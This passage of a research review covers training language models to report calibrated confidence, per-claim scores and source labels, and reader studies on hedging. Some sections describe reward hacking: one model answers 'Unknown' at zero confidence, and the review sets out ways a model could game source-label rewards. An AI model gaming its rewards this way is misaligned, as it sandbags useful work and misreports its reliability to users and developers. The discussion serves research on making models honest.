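Correctness is 1 or 0, and the subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p*². Stating any other confidence would lower the expected reward, and giving an answer more likely to be right would raise it, so the reward favors both accuracy and honest confidence.

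Without the first term, the expected reward for an honest model is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can easily make sure it is wrong by giving a deliberately useless answer. The table compares such an answer, given at 0% confidence, with an honest attempt.

| Chance of being right | Brier term alone | Correctness and Brier term | Correctness and twice the Brier term |
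|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| 60% | −0.24 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| 30% | −0.21 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0% (useless answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This loophole shows up in practice. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When the Brier term was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. The researchers also saw the model answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting the question.

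Doubling the weight of the Brier term made the model give up selectively. On questions about passages, some of which were not supplied, it got 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% when trained only for correctness. The flawed reward did not always do damage. In mathematics, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of problems but hardly changed on another.

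Tan and colleagues work out which rewards close the loophole. The main conditions are that a model's expected reward is highest when it states its confidence honestly, and that an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right. The equally weighted reward meets both. It is also closely related to the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer at a threshold of *t*. Averaging that rule over all thresholds, with weights of 2(1 − *t*), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

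In the paper's experiments, replacing correctness-only training with the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the kind of question the model had trained on. Accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training, so stated confidence was still about 21 points off. The AUROC was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar questions (0.69 and 0.68), so the model's ranking of its answers by confidence carried over better than its stated confidence levels did. For a product like the Torvik, the 0.21 error is probably more relevant than the 0.03.

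Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward still causes problems during training. When a model is overconfident but its confident answers are more often right, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lowering it. This does not contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which covers only the best possible end point, not how easily training reaches it. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They also base the confidence target partly on how many of the model's attempts at the same question were right, which is a steadier signal than the result of a single attempt. On five mathematics tests, their method beat the combined reward by 4.3% on accuracy and cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

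These methods assign one number to each short answer. The chatbot's answer about the Torvik contained a nearly certain claim, a reasonable inference and an invented delay, so no single number could be accurate for all three.

### CURE: a confidence score for every claim

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) developed CURE, a method that trains a model in several stages to reason about a question and then list its atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B.

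The model first learns the format from about 3,000 examples, which start as its own drafts. A program retrieves evidence and checks every claim in a draft against it, and a larger model then corrects the confidence scores. Supported claims get more than 0.8, claims with inconclusive evidence around 0.5, and unsupported claims close to 0.

A round of reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the model's reasoning. Without this step, the model could later earn rewards for true statements that don't answer the question.

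The next step is to train the confidence scores through *preference training*, which makes one of two answers more likely than the other. Liu and Wang sample four answers to each question and take the one with the worst Brier score. The larger model corrects that answer's confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, but doesn't change the claims. In a pair about the Torvik, both answers might give a delay of ten minutes, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Since the claims are the same, the training signal is almost entirely about confidence.

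Finally, reinforcement learning rewards accuracy. A true claim adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The researchers *mask* the words and numbers that express confidence, so this reward doesn't adjust them directly. When the trained model is in use, a program drops claims with confidence below 0.8. The model then writes its answer from the remaining claims and shows their confidence scores.

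### Why one reward pushes confidence up everywhere

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

This is partly because the model can gain much more reward from better claims than from better confidence scores. In the best of these runs, about 84% of the claims were true. At that accuracy, a model would have an average Brier score of 0.134 if it gave every claim 84% confidence and 0.16 if it gave every claim 100%, so it loses only 0.026 points per claim by always being certain. Under the combined reward, it gains two points by replacing a false claim with a true one when both are stated with full confidence.

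This kind of training makes the problem worse by scoring several whole answers to the same question against one another, when those answers usually make different claims. An answer with more true claims also tends to get a higher calibration score, because high confidence suits true claims. The reward therefore gives little indication of which confidence scores were good.

Liu and Wang tried comparing 16 answers at a time and giving the rarer false claims more weight. The AUROC on FactBench, a test of questions that tend to elicit false claims, was still only 0.621, compared with 0.667 for CURE. Accuracy was nearly the same (83.9% and 84.4%), so separate steps mainly improved the confidence scores. Separation wasn't enough by itself, since reinforcement learning on calibration alone gave an AUROC of 0.602, while the preference pairs gave 0.648 at the same stage.

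The combined reward may have worked better for Damani and colleagues because each of their answers had only one confidence score. A long answer about a dehumidifier is much more like the case where the combined reward failed.

### Better claims, but not always better confidence

The biography test is the most relevant to obscure products because it asks for many details about one subject, and the model often lacks them. The table shows the results after each step.

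| | True claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After learning the format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| After training for relevance | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After confidence training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After accuracy training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The trained model made far more true claims than the original model, but its calibration error was higher. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's low calibration error to uniformly low confidence on a subject where it was often wrong. That would explain the low error, but uniform confidence would also give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691. Its confidence evidently did separate true claims from false ones, slightly better than CURE's did.

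The comparison is also uneven, because the original model stated no confidence and the researchers estimated it from the probabilities of its words. CURE raised the AUROC on the other two tests, from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. Some of the gain in true claims may come from leaving out doubtful ones, although on a separate test CURE covered about as many of the expected facts as the original model.

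The method can't supply facts that a model lacks. When Liu and Wang applied it to Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, only 24.6% of the claims in the biographies the model wrote were true after all the training.

CURE also depends on finding evidence. A search for the Torvik might return a few shop listings, and the checking program would probably find the evidence inconclusive for both the coil sensor and the ten-minute delay, whether or not the machine had either. A model trained on enough examples like these could learn to give every claim about an obscure product a confidence of about 0.5. That would be better than false certainty, but the owner still couldn't tell which claim was likely and which was arbitrary.

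### Scores and hedges beside the claims

CURE drops doubtful claims, which would include some useful inferences. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps doubtful claims and trains the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A checking model grades the sentences on the same scale, and the reward is higher the closer the two scores are. The reward uses a logarithm, so it penalizes confident errors especially heavily.

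Zhang and colleagues also tried training on preference pairs, in which both answers contain the same sentences but one has the checker's scores and the other has random wrong scores. The model writes its scores as it answers, which makes the method about 20 times faster than comparing repeated answers. The model can also score a fixed text, so researchers can compare several models on the same sentences.

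One score per sentence is still fairly coarse. The sentence "A sensor on the coil starts a defrost after ten minutes" contains both a likely claim and an unlikely one. The confidence reward also doesn't penalise a false sentence with a low score, so a model could earn it by writing obvious falsehoods scored 0 or platitudes scored 10. Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for being informative and for following the format, which should discourage this.

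In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to hedge in ordinary words, without using an answer key. They ask a model each question ten times and measure how often the other answers contradict a given one. They then choose a hedge from a list based on how people interpret such words. For example, an answer that agrees with 70–80% of the others is "quite likely", and one that agrees with 40–55% is "possible". Another model rewrites the answer to include the hedge, and they train the first model on the result.

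The researchers scored how well the wording matched the model's consistency, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. On questions about little-known subjects, OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Generating the training data and fine-tuning took less than a day on one GPU.

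Prompting takes less effort than training but improved the score less here. Asking the same model to express its uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses more elaborate instructions that tell a model to reflect on its uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default and need explicit prompting or fine-tuning to do better.

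Training on consistency could make one error about the Torvik worse. If a model named a coil sensor on all ten tries, this method would teach it to write, "It is certain that the Torvik has a sensor on the coil." That would mislead the owner of an unusual machine more than the original flat statement.

### Training models to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate report on how well it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it took a shortcut.

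Yona and colleagues note that this skill does not carry over to hallucinations, and there is a plausible reason. If a model ignores an instruction, it can compare the instruction with its answer, because both are in the conversation. But if it makes up a ten-minute delay, nothing in the conversation shows that the delay is wrong. A model can't confess an error it can't detect, so a poor result on hallucinations doesn't show that it is hiding anything.

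The format would suit source labels well. "I assumed a coil sensor because most dehumidifiers have one" is a report on what the model did, and it could be honest even if the Torvik had no coil sensor. But it would be much harder to check than a report of a broken instruction, because the grader would need to know what the model had learned about the Torvik.

### Two attempts to train labels for sources

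Training for calibrated confidence rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and training for faithful hedges rewards it when its hedges reflect how consistent its answers are. Neither reward depends on where a claim came from, so the model gets no reward for indicating whether it recalled or inferred the coil sensor.

Two methods from 2026 train models to report sources, although neither separates recall from inference. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to cite documents supplied with the question. After each sentence, the model lists the source sentences it relied on and labels the relation as quotation, compression or inference. If the Torvik's manual mentioned a temperature sensor on the coil, and the model concluded that the sensor controls the defrost, the right label would be "inference".

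Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose labels for thousands of answers and had people check the labels. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the labeled answers, first with examples and then with rewards for both the answer and its labels. A label counted as correct only if it named the right document, sentence and relation. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the training.

| | F1 score for labels | Overall quality (1–5) |
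|---|---|---|
| Full training | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| Examples only, no rewards | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| Reward for labels only | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| Reward for answers only | 24.7 | 2.20 |

The model's F1 score was 32.5 before training, so the examples account for most of the improvement in labels. Rewarding only the labels improved them but made the answers worse, and rewarding only the answers ruined the labels. A reward for labels probably always needs a second reward to keep the answers useful.

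Quotation was the easiest relation to label, and inference was much harder. That is discouraging for explanations of mechanisms, where inference matters most. The model also had the evidence in its input during this task, but it has no such text when it uses what it learned about other dehumidifiers to infer that a particular dehumidifier has a sensor.

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to report which training dataset an answer came from. They used five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about fictional authors. Each training example appeared twice, once unchanged and once with a signal before the question and the dataset's name after the answer. When developers later include the signal, the model adds a dataset's name to its reply. The names were right about 96% of the time.

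A model that names the right dataset isn't necessarily labeling recalled claims, because the datasets are easy to tell apart. Mo and colleagues trained a much smaller model to sort the answers by dataset, and it was right about 98% of the time without access to the first model's internals. The tests also used questions held out of training, so a correct name doesn't show that the model had learned that particular answer from that dataset, and may only show that the question resembled others in it.

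To rule out writing style as a clue, Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single letter. The model still named the right dataset most of the time, while the outside methods failed badly. This is good evidence that its choice of dataset name didn't depend on the wording of the answer. But the model could still read the question, and a medical question strongly suggests that the answer belongs to the medical dataset.

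### What training on source labels would need

Researchers could base a training set on the fictional manuals proposed earlier, which include some facts about each machine and leave out others. After training on the manuals, the model would describe the machines and label its claims. A program would then check whether each claim was in the manual. As in CURE and LoVeC, researchers could build pairs of answers with identical claims and different labels, and train the model to prefer the correct labels. Any later training for accuracy would have to mask the labels, or the model might learn to write whichever label tends to accompany true claims.

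Training a model to label its claims could also teach it the claims themselves. After often seeing the example "The Torvik has a coil sensor (inferred from similar machines)," the model could recall that the Torvik has a coil sensor, and "inferred" would no longer be the right label. The test should therefore use machines whose missing details never appeared in the label examples.

It should also include other kinds of products, such as software libraries. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not settled whether a model's ability to monitor itself is general or specific to a task. A model might learn to label claims about dehumidifiers correctly and still present a library function it invented as one it recalled.

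### How a model could game the labels

The simplest way for a model to game the reward is to give every claim the same label. If the reward is based on balanced accuracy, which gives recalled and inferred claims equal total weight, a model that does this would score 50%.

Researchers could also let the model state a probability that it had recalled a claim, and score this with a Brier term. If recalled and inferred claims had equal total weight, a model that always wrote 50% would score 0.25, and it could improve only by distinguishing some recalled claims from inferred ones. If the model's internal activity contained no usable difference between the two, 50% would be the right estimate, and more training of this kind wouldn't help.

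A model could also leave out claims whose source is hard to judge, a milder version of answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. As with GenProve, a separate reward for useful answers should reduce the incentive to do this.

Labels based on a claim's topic would be harder to detect. A model might learn to label numbers as guesses, details about parts as inferences, and anything about a famous brand as recalled. These labels would often be right and would look sensible to a reader. But the model would label a ten-minute delay as a guess even if it had learned the delay from the manual.

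Swapping the manuals between two copies of a model, as in the test proposed earlier, would expose this. If both copies state that the Torvik waits ten minutes, but only one learned this from a manual, that copy should label the claim "recalled" and the other "guessed". With enough such pairs, a program that read only the questions and answers would be right half the time, since the text is the same in both cases. A model that did clearly better would have to be using something it learned from its own manual.

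## How readers respond to explanations and to stated uncertainty

An accurate source label helps the owner of an iced-up dehumidifier only if the owner notices, understands and acts on it. Without a label, the owner would have to spot the false claim without help, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand machines.

### Why a false mechanism is hard to catch

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this. After seeing examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

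Study participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes most people's understanding of how things work as coarse, full of gaps, and often inconsistent.

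This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Torvik owners can empty the tank and set the humidity, and may feel that they know how the machine works. But they would do both the same way whether it used a coil sensor or a room thermostat, so knowing how to do them doesn't help owners spot a wrong answer. Feeling that they understand the machine may also discourage people from checking. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, some participants overlooked the explanations that came with answers because they felt confident in their own understanding.

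Following the advice may not reveal the error either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right, and the wrong explanations were still coherent. Suppose the chatbot told the owner to move the Torvik to a warmer room because the coil sensor was triggering too often. The ice would melt whether or not the machine had a coil sensor, and the owner would probably take this as confirmation of the explanation.

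### Long explanations and matched wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

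With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75–0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at judging them (an AUROC of 0.54 for the long ones and 0.57 for the shortest). Another paragraph about refrigerant would probably make the chatbot's answer about the Torvik more convincing, even if the paragraph contained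 nothing specific to the Torvik.

When the model's wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched its internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this condition by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match, which is reasonable but less direct than testing a separate group.

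The matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. Someone asking about their own dehumidifier has an advantage, because they can check the answer against the machine and perhaps the manual.

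A single hedge can be enough for a short answer to an exam or trivia question, but not for a whole explanation of how a defrost cycle works. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer, open-ended questions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. Everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the answers had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

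People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggests that these hedges helped because people accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so readers couldn't use a hedge to tell whether an answer was right. Accuracy probably rose anyway because half of the answers were wrong and a little doubt led people to question them. If the system had been right 95% of the time, hedging at random might well have done more harm than good. Questions about obscure products are likely closer to the experiment's conditions, since models get more of them wrong.

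The phrase that comes with an answer can make a large difference to how often people rely on the answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured this with a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024).

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
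| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 84% is too large for that. If the chatbot is 80% confident that the Torvik has a coil sensor, "most likely" would be about right, while "I'm not sure, maybe" would lead almost everyone to discard a useful inference. These figures come from trivia, where readers have only the phrase to judge by. In a technical explanation, the chatbot can add that most similar machines have a sensor, and the reader may give this more weight than the hedge.

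### Doubting, checking and relying

A reader who doubts a claim may still not check it. O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey reviewed research on people who get false advice from chatbots, and O'Laughlin's employer, the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), published a summary. The reviewers distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), which researchers often conflate. An owner could doubt the ten-minute delay, not look it up, and plan around it anyway.

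Surveys give different impressions of how often people check AI answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never checked its answers, and only 14 said they always did. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), found that 66% of employees rely on output from language models without verifying its accuracy. These findings are compatible because someone who checks some answers can rely on others without checking.

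In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents recalled getting at least one inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the past 30 days. They could report only the errors they noticed, which probably excludes most made-up explanations of how a product or system works. Respondents most often checked answers by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common checks, so a confidence label that appears only on request would reach few readers.

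Reading reliable information first may not fully protect people from an AI's false claims. *When Hallucinations Travel* describes two preregistered experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people read standardised information, then received an AI's reply and chose a medication. In the first experiment, replies with more severe falsehoods changed how participants understood one of the risks.

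### Marks on individual claims

The evidence is mixed on whether marking uncertainty on each claim works better than giving one warning for the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

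Shading words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without marks). Scores for reasoning steps did not change agreement, but they led people to search the web for 25% of the questions instead of 34% and to click fewer links. In every group, between 62% and 66% of final answers were right, with no significant differences between groups.

Oddly, red shading increased agreement. Perhaps readers assumed the unshaded words had been checked. If so, shading only the word "ten" in the answer about the Torvik could make readers more confident about the coil sensor. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the step scores felt able to judge the answer without outside sources. Source labels could have the same effect if an owner who read "inferred from similar machines" felt informed enough not to check the manual.

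The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finer marks, because each level had its own display and its own way of estimating uncertainty. The researchers also chose estimates typical of current methods, which are often overconfident, so more accurate marks might have helped more.

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do and colleagues (2024) tested six designs for showing how factual an answer was, and all six raised trust in the model. People who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust, especially when the design marked phrases, while people who had doubted it raised theirs. The marks may have corrected both groups, but they may not explain the whole change, because people who give a very high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate second one anyway.

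In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight doubtful passages in long answers about people, events and science. Readers were often suspicious of very specific details, vague statements and contradictions. For example, one reader noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. On unfamiliar subjects, readers tended to doubt the text in general rather than particular points.

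Someone with these habits might question the ten-minute delay. The claim about the coil sensor would be harder to catch, because it is neither suspiciously precise nor vague and contradicts nothing else in the answer. These readers were also looking for errors because the researchers had asked them to.

Mei and colleagues then built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer by priority, gives context for judging each one, and suggests what to do. Eighteen people used both this tool and ordinary confidence marks, with a limit on how much they could check. They checked more efficiently with the tool and found the task less demanding. The test was small, but it supports using source labels rather than scores alone, because the labels also give a reason for doubt.

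### Confidence labels against source labels

Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels with source labels. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or caring for a snake plant. Some saw the answer with no label. The others saw one of these below it: a high or low confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence. The source icons showed where information supposedly came from, but not whether the model had recalled or inferred it.

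On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, which shows that a plausible tone can make errors hard to notice. Ratings differed by a similar amount between answers shown with high-confidence indicators (3.77) and those shown with low-confidence indicators (3.62). Confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, but the type of indicator no longer made a difference once people learned whether the answer was right.

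The experiment could not show whether source labels lead to better checking, because participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources. Some evidence suggests that sources help when people can use them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

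Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check again. A label such as "Inferred from similar machines" seems harder to misread in this way, but the experiment did not include such labels.

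*HoT* (2025) presents a method for highlighting facts in an answer that come from the user's input, and raises the concern that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. A second model rated the highlights and gave low confidence to 13.8% of those in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. Showing readers these ratings might help a little, but the second model gave high confidence to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers.

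### Whether frequent hedges backfire

Developers may worry that hedges make good answers look weak, or that people will learn to ignore them. The first concern has clear support. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence in an answer, and in the trivia task, people almost never relied on an answer with "maybe". Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. These results are a good reason to choose hedges carefully and attach them only to claims that need them.

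There is less evidence that people stop noticing hedges. In the medical experiment, half of the answers in the first-person condition contained a hedge, and people still responded to the hedges. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 40 answers expressed some doubt, and the wording still had a strong effect. But these experiments were single sessions. Someone who has read "probably" in chatbot answers every day for a year may pay less attention to it.

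Confident errors also reduce trust. Interviewees told Warren and colleagues that low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one would put them off the chatbot. In the experiment, learning the truth reduced trust by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one.

A chatbot loses this trust only when the reader discovers the error, and few owners will ever time a defrost cycle.
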